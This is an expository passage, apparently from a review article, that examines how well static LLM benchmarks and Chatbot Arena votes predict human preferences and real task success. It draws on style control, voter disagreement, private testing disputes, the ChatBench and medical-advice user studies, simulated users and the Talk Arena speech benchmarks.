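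Researchers still run the benchmark on small models. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists a training method from May 2026 that raised a version of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.1% to 27.9%. That 3.8-point gain is smaller than the five points Claude 2.1 gained, after length control, from a single request for more detail.

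## What arena votes reward and how reliable they are

Most of the correlations above use Chatbot Arena's ratings as the standard, so anything that skews or changes the ratings can also change the correlations, even if the benchmarks stay the same. Voters may reward formatting, different groups of voters may want different things, and a developer may enter a model version that nobody else can use. The site has also changed its rules several times since 2023.

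### Style control

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place in the arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed results like this partly to voters' liking for long and heavily formatted answers, and introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For each feature f, the difference between answers A and B is

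(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After rescaling each difference to a standard deviation of 1, the regression fits

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where the z values are the rescaled differences and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The style-controlled rating is the strength alone, converted to the arena's usual scale. It predicts which model would win if both answers had the same style. Length control in AlpacaEval is a similar idea, but it corrects a judging model's verdicts, while style control corrects people's votes.

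In the *RSI Arena* experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the same four coefficients to each of their two rounds of votes in 2026. The brackets show 95% intervals, which LMSYS did not report for its 2024 values.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first stage | *RSI Arena*, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
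| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%, of the time. This equals an advantage of 43 rating points. The 2024 coefficient for lists equals only about five points.

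The length effect from 2024 is consistent with both later estimates, but lists clearly mattered more to the 2026 voters. The effect of bold text disappeared between two rounds about a week apart. Longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so with only 795 and 1,096 votes the regression can't reliably separate the three effects. The models had changed as well, and some wrote much longer answers in the second round. The coefficients may therefore not hold for a different set of votes.

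Length has by far the largest coefficient in the LMSYS data, but controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks more. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to eighth. Controlling for both put it tenth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth, while GPT-4o mini fell to 11th and Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to 18th.

The corrected ranking is better for some purposes and the raw votes for others. In a set of extra battles at the end of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA Instruct beat the model that GPT-6 Astra trained by 39 votes to 18, yet their style-controlled ratings in that stage were only seven points apart. The raw votes are better for a developer who wants to know which answers people will choose. Style control is more useful for judging whether the content is better. Like length control, though, it can remove credit for useful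 detail, as LMSYS acknowledged.

According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. The comparisons from the spring of 2024, including the 0.98 correlation for AlpacaEval, used ratings without style control, so new correlations with the default leaderboard measure agreement with a different ranking. For the 20 leading models that LMSYS lists, the rankings with and without style control have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.76, so a benchmark that matched one perfectly would correlate only that strongly with the other.

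Style-controlled ratings vary in what they correct for, and they are not the default in every arena. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone because newer models had begun to sound more expressive. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site made uncorrected ratings the default for Search Arena, where style affects votes differently.

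### How noise lowers a correlation

An arena rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Think of each as a true value plus a random error. If the errors on the two sides are independent, they don't change how the benchmark and the ratings vary together, but they do make both sets of numbers more spread out. Pearson's r divides the shared variation by the spread, so it falls:

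r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the models.

Suppose each arena rating has a standard error of 6 points, and the true correlation between arena ratings and benchmark scores is 0.9. For a wide range of models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points, the reliability of the ratings is 80²/(80² + 6²) = 0.99. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.98, noise lowers the observed correlation only slightly, to 0.89. For ten leading models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the ratings' reliability falls to 0.74. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.80 for those models, the observed correlation is 0.69.

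This loss comes on top of range restriction, which can lower the true correlation too.

### Differences between voters

A single ranking represents individual voters well only if they broadly want the same thing. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested whether they do, using an early set of Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 users. It calculated a separate ranking of the models for each of the 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles, then compared each one with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average Spearman correlation was 0.04, and for 57% of these voters it was below 0.1.

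Taken literally, this means the leaderboard has almost no relation to what a typical voter prefers, but there is little data for each voter. These voters submitted only 59 different requests each on average, and the data cover 20 models. Each vote involves two models, so a typical model had about six battles per voter. A voter with 25 votes saw each model only two or three times.

The noise formula gives a rough idea of what to expect from so few votes. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and a voter shares the majority's tastes exactly. Six battles per model leave a standard error of about 142 points, so the reliability of that voter's ranking is about 0.33. If the aggregate ranking is nearly free of noise, the expected correlation between the two rankings is √0.33, or about 0.58. With 25 votes, the expected correlation is about 0.41. The standard error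 formula works poorly for so few battles, so these figures are approximate, but they show that even a voter who shares the majority's tastes would seem to disagree with the leaderboard.

Gârbacea and colleagues also used Elo ratings to calculate each person's ranking from the same votes, and got an average correlation of 0.43, close to what the formula predicts for voters who all agree. Elo and Bradley–Terry handle scarce data very differently. A model that has won all its battles has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, since a higher one always fits the votes better. Elo starts every model at 1000 and changes its rating by at most 32 points per vote, which prevents such extremes.

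A voter's Elo ratings use only that voter's votes, so smoothing can pull the models' ratings toward 1000 but not toward an order that other people chose. Gârbacea and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that Elo hides real disagreement by smoothing each person's ratings toward the aggregate. The 0.43 must come largely from the voters' own preferences, and the 0.04 probably reflects a fitting problem more than a difference in taste.

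They did find some signs that people's tastes really differ. A model that predicted each person's Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their requests had 35% less error than guessing the average. However, the test covered only 18 people, who were also used to choose the prediction model, so the 35% figure is probably too high. A better test would split each voter's votes at random into two halves. If the halves agreed with each other more than either agreed with other people's votes, the voter would have stable tastes of their own.

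In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 89,000 arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages to look for differences between groups. They report that 72% of the votes that picked a winner cancel out, because other people voted the opposite way on the same pair of models.

That figure doesn't show that voters disagree about what makes a good answer, because it could arise even if they all had the same tastes and the models did well on different requests. For a gap of 100 points, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the higher-rated model wins 64% of battles. The 36% of votes for the lower-rated model then cancel an equal number for the other, so 72% of the votes cancel.

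Moondra and colleagues also found that five different rankings together covered over 96% of votes, meaning that at least one of the five predicted each of those votes well. The single global ranking covered 21%. But five confident rankings that each got a random half of the votes right would cover about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), so the 96% figure isn't good evidence for five kinds of voter.

The evidence on language is more convincing. Models' ratings were much further apart within a language or language family than in the global ranking, which suggests that people who use the same language agree more. Some of these groups had as few as 50 votes, and groups that small can produce extreme ratings by chance. But ratings from random groups of votes were not as widely spread, so chance can't be the whole explanation if the random groups were equally small. The five highest-ranked models each moved by 5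 to 14 places on average between the global ranking and those for language families. One of them, Grok 4, came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

The data don't identify voters, so a few active people could account for much of the model ranking in a language with few votes. A model may also write worse Arabic than English, so Arabic and English speakers could rank models differently even if they had identical tastes. Either way, an English benchmark may predict English-language votes well and votes in other languages poorly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

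### How few votes can change the top ranks

Rankings near the top of the leaderboard can depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Removing two of 57,477 arena votes was enough. In those two votes, one GPT-4 Turbo version had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of a newer GPT-4 Turbo into first place. Removing three votes changed which model was fifth.

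This is less serious than it sounds, because the method selects the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result also depends on the leaders being nearly tied. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team. The human votes on MT-Bench were much more stable, and changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to expert voters and carefully written questions, but the comparison had only six models.

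Swapping first and second place barely affects a correlation across many models. If the benchmark ranks them next to each other, the swap changes Spearman's ρ by 0.0002 with 38 models and by 0.06 with six. With 38 models, the change can't exceed about 0.008, however far apart the benchmark ranks them. The order of the leaders matters much more to a company that wants to advertise a first-place ranking, and to studies that compare only a few leading models.

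### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, the arena listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena added the downloadable version and said it would change its policies.

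A researcher who took Maverick's rating from the arena leaderboard and ran MMLU on the downloadable model would have compared two different models, and the resulting error would have looked like a failure of the benchmark.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a much broader criticism, based on about two million battles and 243 models. The study began after Cohere, a language model developer, noticed that its own model appeared in fewer battles than its competitors' did. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere and that some had entered models in the arena. Arena published a reply disputing many of the claims.

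| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few developers could test many unreleased versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. | The testing policy has been public since March 2024. Any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows, and Cohere itself tested nine. |
| Testing ten versions can raise the best score by about 100 points. | The figure comes from a simulation with arbitrary settings. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive. |
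| Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069. | Their confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
| Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. | Open models account for 40.9%. The site shows the best models more often to give users better answers. |
| Training on arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. | Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't apply to human votes. |
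| The site almost stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. | The site will mark retired models explicitly. |

The disagreement over data is smaller than it looks. Arena was responding to a figure of 8.8%, which leaves out models such as Llama, whose developers publish the weights but not everything needed to rebuild them. Singh and colleagues count those models separately, and their two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Neither figure changes the point that two companies received about 40% of the data.

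The gain from private testing depends on how much the versions differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A 100-point gain therefore requires a standard deviation of 65 points, which is a lot for versions of the same model. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues give a gain of only about 50 points from 20 versions, which requires a standard deviation of 27 points. Arena's estimate of 11 points from 50 tests requires a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is roughly the sampling error in a rating from 3,000 votes, so Arena's estimate is consistent with versions that are equally good and whose scores differ only by luck.

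Singh and colleagues also tried this in the real arena, using two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Cohere model that had both looked promising in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points. One pair isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that scores for real versions can differ by more than chance would explain.

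Arena is right that new votes will remove a gain due to luck, but they won't remove a gain that comes from picking the version whose answers arena voters like best. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is still a problem when comparing benchmarks with votes, because some developers chose their entries by arena score and others did not. Two models with the same benchmark scores could have different ratings partly because one developer tried 27 versions and the other tried one.

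The training experiment points to a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model and drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from arena battles. The Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's objection is fair, since nobody measured whether human voters would prefer the trained models. Still, the result shows that training on one kind of prompt can raise one benchmark score without raising another that usually rises with it. Developers also have a reason to train this way, because people use arena scores to assess billions of dollars of investment, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

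### Changes to the rules since 2025

Arena has since addressed some of these problems. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its filter for conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. It also gave more weight to rarely seen pairings. In September, it added a filter for people whose voting looked arbitrary, and a "preliminary" label that stays on models it had tested anonymously before release until enough new votes arrive. A new data pipeline in January 2026 applied the filters more consistently and changed the rankings very little.

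Arena made a larger change on May 12, 2026, when it began counting votes from sessions that users had started with a single model. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. The votes come from longer conversations with harder requests and more coding, so counting them partly addresses the criticism that arena votes mostly follow a single short exchange.

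The new votes have their own biases toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the one the voter had already been talking to. Arena adjusts for both as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression. The new votes may also make the arena's rankings agree more with benchmarks that have hard questions. If a benchmark's correlation with the arena rises after May 2026, the change in votes could be the reason.

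### Why a shared bias raises a correlation

The noise formula assumes that errors in the benchmark are unrelated to errors in the votes. If the benchmark and the votes have the same bias, they can correlate more strongly with each other than either does with quality.

Suppose correctness accounts for half of the variance in a benchmark's scores and half of the variance in users' ratings. If the remaining halves are unrelated, the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.5. If the remaining half of each reflects the same preference for confident, polished writing, the correlation is 1. In either case, scores and ratings each have a correlation of about 0.71 with correctness.

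People and LLM judges seem to share biases of this kind. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

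This makes a high correlation with votes harder to interpret for benchmarks with LLM judges, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than for MMLU. MMLU is graded with an answer key, which gives no credit for a confident tone, so it has less opportunity to share the voters' biases. A shared bias helps a benchmark predict votes, but it also makes the benchmark look like a better measure of correctness than it is. Today's default leaderboard uses style control, which removes some of the shared bias from the ratings, so a judge that favors long answers would probably correlate less well with it than with the uncorrected leaderboard.

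## Studies of what users achieve with a model

An arena vote records which of two answers a person liked better, but not whether the answer helped. Some researchers test this by giving people a task with a known solution, letting them work on it with a model, and checking the result. Static benchmarks have so far predicted poorly how well people do on such tasks, although most studies compare only two or three models.

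### Preference and task success

People don't always prefer the model that helps them most. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks, either unaided or with one of seven models. Those who could chat with CodeLlama 34B finished a task 22.8% faster on average than those who could chat with the 7B version. Yet participants rated the 34B model less helpful across chat and autocomplete together, at 3.3 out of 10 against 4.2 for the 7B model. One reason may be that the 34B model took about ten seconds to reply in the chat, twice as long as the 7B model.

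HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, ranked the models in roughly the right order but poorly predicted the size of the gaps between them. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on it than CodeLlama 34B, but programmers who chatted with GPT-3.5 were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o did not significantly improve on GPT-3.5.

People may also be unable to tell which answer is right. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favorably and similarly. Both panels were small, but these laypeople's votes would have been unlikely to identify the most accurate model.

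### MMLU questions turned into conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested whether MMLU scores predict what users achieve. They paid 650 online workers $5 each, plus ten cents per correct answer, to answer questions from a set of 396 MMLU questions in five subjects. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Workers had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could otherwise use it as they liked, except that they could not copy and paste the question.

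For comparison, Chang and colleagues asked each model every question 50 times in each of several formats. One was MMLU's usual letter-only format. In another, called free text, the model received only the question and its options. GPT-4o then extracted the final choice from the model's free-form response.

| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | User alone | User with model |
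|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary math | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, high school math | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, college math | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama, elementary math | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| Llama, high school math | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama, college math | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% |
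| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

The last column gives the accuracy of participants who used the chatbot from the start. Others had to try each question alone first, and their accuracy with the chatbot differed from these figures by at most six points.

The letter-only scores differed from the users' accuracy by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. About half of the mismatch therefore came from the letter-only format, which doesn't let a model work through a math problem.

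The remaining mismatch went in both directions. In every subject except moral scenarios, GPT-4o alone scored higher than the people who used it. People who used Llama scored either within two points of Llama alone or higher. On moral scenarios, people scored highest without a chatbot, though the seven-point drop with Llama could be due to chance.

The average gap between the two models shrank from about 25 points when they were tested alone to 9 when people used them. The model that scored higher on the benchmark also did better with users in all five subjects, so the rankings agreed perfectly. But a developer deciding whether a small, cheap model is good enough needs to know the size of the gap, which the benchmark greatly overstated.

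MMLU also predicted poorly which questions users would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and user accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been exactly as accurate as the model on each question, so the small number of answers per question explains little of why the correlation was so low. The 0.45 isn't comparable with the arena correlations of 0.8 or 0.9, because those are across models rather than questions.

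Chang and colleagues banned pasting because they wanted to imitate people who have a question in mind but not in writing. The ban makes the test harder than some ordinary use. A student who pastes in a homework problem, for example, should get close to the free-text accuracy.

### Medical scenarios

The gap between model and user was much larger in a randomized trial of medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed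 the relevant conditions.

One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
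| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies a rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

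Part of the 60-point gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so naming more conditions raised the chance of being correct. Participants named only 1.33 on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group, which was scored by the same rule, did better than the model users.

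In a survey afterward, Bean and colleagues nevertheless found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. Researchers who asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that GPT-4o had helped.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. A model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well its users did on that scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself, because one scenario had only six matching questions and another only ten. The gap between model scores and user results is better supported,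 since users named relevant conditions less often than the model answered exam questions correctly in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

### How a correct answer gets lost

A benchmark tests whether a model can correctly answer a complete question. A user has to decide which facts to mention, understand the reply and decide whether to believe it. A failure at any of these steps can leave the user without the correct answer, even if the model would have given it in response to the complete question.

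Bean and colleagues read 30 of the medical conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two other users each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The first answer was still bad because the other symptoms were alarming enough to call for emergency care.

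Incomplete questions were also a problem in ChatBench. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. The chatbot gave the correct answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In most of them, the user's first request did not closely restate the question, and it often left out something essential to a math problem.

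Users in the medical trial left out even more of the correct answers that the models gave them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues conclude that people may be unable to recognize the best suggestions. That is probably true, but the models also made the choice difficult by suggesting about two wrong conditions for every relevant one.

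Users also sometimes correct a poor answer. Among the ChatBench participants who first answered each question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after they consulted the chatbot, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

A simple formula shows how these steps affect a comparison of two models. If the user can't solve the problem any other way, then

P(user is right) = P(user gives the key facts) × P(model is right, given the facts) × P(user accepts the right answer)

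A benchmark measures only how often the model answers correctly when it has the key facts. Suppose model A scores 95% and model B 85%, and that with either model, users give the key facts 60% of the time and accept a right answer 70% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 40% with A and 36% with B, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 4. If B also asks follow-up questions that get users to give the key facts 75% of the time, its users succeed about 45% of the time, which makes B more useful than A despite its lower benchmark score.

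Doctors get the key facts by questioning the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question already contains the relevant history, so it can't test whether a model would ask for it.

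### Simulated users

Recruiting real users is expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. These simulated users tend to be easier to help than real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across the ten scenarios, their success rates at naming conditions were unrelated to people's, and their success rates at choosing what to do were only weakly related.

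Chang and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4o to act as a user with an MMLU question. They compared several ways of predicting how accurate real users would be on each question.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with users of GPT-4o | Correlation with users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, prompted only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

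Adding a simulated user made the predictions worse until Chang and colleagues trained it on real conversations about other questions from the same study. Even then, the predictions for Llama were only slightly better than those based on the model's own accuracy. A developer would also need to collect human conversations to train the simulated user, and simulation was meant to avoid that expense.

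Simulators from 2025 have the same fault in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or booking a flight, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People often wrote short messages and held back details, while simulators were politer and gave more information at once. In a small test, a prompt that described how real customers behave made simulators match people less closely overall.

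The automatic check is also a doubtful measure of success. Of the conversations that failed the check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have missed an agent's mistakes, but the check can also reject a valid solution that its designers didn't expect.

How accurately a simulated user predicts an agent's success with real users depends on who those users are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 τ-bench tasks, chosen so that its average success rate with a simulated user was 50%. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was less accurate on individual tasks. On the three tasks that the agent had never completed with the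 simulator, American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because an observed success rate of zero in five attempts may underestimate the true rate but can't overestimate it.

Simulators may be better at ranking models than at estimating success rates. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked assistants much as people did. SimulatorArena covered only math tutoring and document writing.

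### Studies from 2026

The models in ChatBench and the medical trial date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger, but much of the new medical evidence still comes from tests without users. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, that worked through standard clinical cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses first. The older models in the medical trial had also done very well without users, so the newer models' high scores on the final diagnosis don't show that patients would now do better.

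*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems. All three still made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases. According to the paper, the results don't establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models averaged over 17% accuracy, while novices with only the internet averaged about 5%. On many of the benchmarks, the novices with models came close to or exceeded the accuracy of the models alone. This suggests that on at least some tasks, people can do nearly as well with a model as it does alone. However, these novices were given set problems, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to describe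 and may leave out one that the model needs.

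## Blind votes on answers to spoken questions

In all the studies described so far, people typed their requests. Developers of systems that users speak to also rely on static benchmarks, and Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to test whether those benchmarks predict which systems users prefer. They found weak agreement at best, whereas they cited correlations above 0.8 for text. They posted a preprint in February 2025 and published the paper at the ACL conference in July with the same main results.

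Five of the six systems were large audio models, which are language models that take sound directly as input. The sixth was a pipeline, in which a speech recognizer transcribes what the user said and a text-only language model answers the transcript.

### How Talk Arena collected votes

Talk Arena works like Chatbot Arena, except that participants speak their requests into a microphone. Two models answer each request in writing, and participants can explain their votes by typing or speaking. The answers appear one character at a time because participants might otherwise learn to recognize a model by the chunks in which it produces text.

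The 484 participants lived in the United States and had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before. Li and colleagues asked them to try anything they would expect a voice assistant to do, and gave no examples that might influence their choice. Participants received $2.50 for ten votes.

Six systems make 15 pairs. For each pair, 50 people cast ten votes each, for a total of 7,500 votes. With 500 votes per pair, the margin of error on a win rate is about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's ten votes are likely to be alike. Li and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes.

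The commercial systems were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open ones were Qwen2-Audio, DiVA and Typhoon, a model with Thai training data. The pipeline combined OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer with Llama 3 8B, a small text model from Meta. Members of the research team had helped build DiVA, which finished second, and Typhoon, which finished last, but voters couldn't see the models' names.

### Twenty tests of speech understanding

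The 20 static benchmarks came from two existing collections for audio models.

| What the benchmarks test | Tasks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's feelings and intentions | Detect humor, sarcasm, intent and emotion | 5 |
| Who is speaking | Identify language, accent, age, gender and the relationship between two speakers | 7 |
| What the speech contains | Transcribe it, locate a word in it, pick out names and other details, answer questions about it, follow spoken instructions | 8 |

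One intent question asks whether the speaker wants to check an alarm, remove one, set one or turn down the volume. Because some models are sensitive to wording, Li and colleagues phrased each task in three ways and averaged the scores.

They scored the classification tasks by macro F1, which gives each possible answer a score for how reliably the system uses it and then averages those scores. If half the clips are sarcastic, a system that labels every clip "not sarcastic" gets 67% for that answer and 0% for "sarcastic". Its macro F1 is 33%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A score below chance can mean that a system favored one answer or didn't choose any of the options.

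On the 11 classification tasks, 38 of the six systems' 66 scores were below the random baseline. GPT-4o scored 13.6 on gender, where guessing would give 50. A system that usually declined to guess a speaker's gender would get a score like that, and few users would mind. Many of the benchmarks therefore gave little evidence about which system understood speech best.

### The users' ranking and the benchmarks' rankings

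Li and colleagues ran static tests of nine systems on 14 tasks. GPT-4o did best, coming first on six tasks and in the top three on 11. Users preferred the pipeline, followed by DiVA, although the pipeline was in the top three only once, on accents.

The table lists the systems in order of user preference. The last row gives each measure's rank correlation with that order, calculated from the published scores. Transcription is measured by error rate, so lower is better, and its correlation accounts for this.

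| System | Instructions | Questions | Transcription errors | Names and details | Accent | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 56.5 | 0.25 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| DiVA | 66.6 | 50.5 | 0.83 | 18.8 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 65.2 | 0.19 | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2 | 64.2 | 0.17 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 62.6 | 62.3 | 0.16 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 12.3 |
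| Typhoon | 68.3 | 52.6 | 0.50 | 38.5 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Random guessing | – | – | – | 25.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Spearman's ρ with users | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.89 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

No single benchmark exceeded ρ = 0.49 or τ = 0.33. Accent recognition reached both values, putting 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order as users did. This agreement is probably a coincidence, since telling Canadian from Australian English helps little in answering most requests.

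Instruction following is the task closest to what participants did, yet its scores put Typhoon first and the pipeline last, and users ranked those two the other way around. The correlation for the other four systems is 0.80. Excluding two systems because they don't fit isn't a fair analysis, but it shows how much they can change the result.

DiVA's transcription score is also misleading. Users liked DiVA second best despite its high error rate of 0.83. Its developers trained it to reproduce a text model's responses, so it may well have answered or paraphrased recordings that it was supposed to transcribe. The error rate therefore doesn't show that it misunderstood them.

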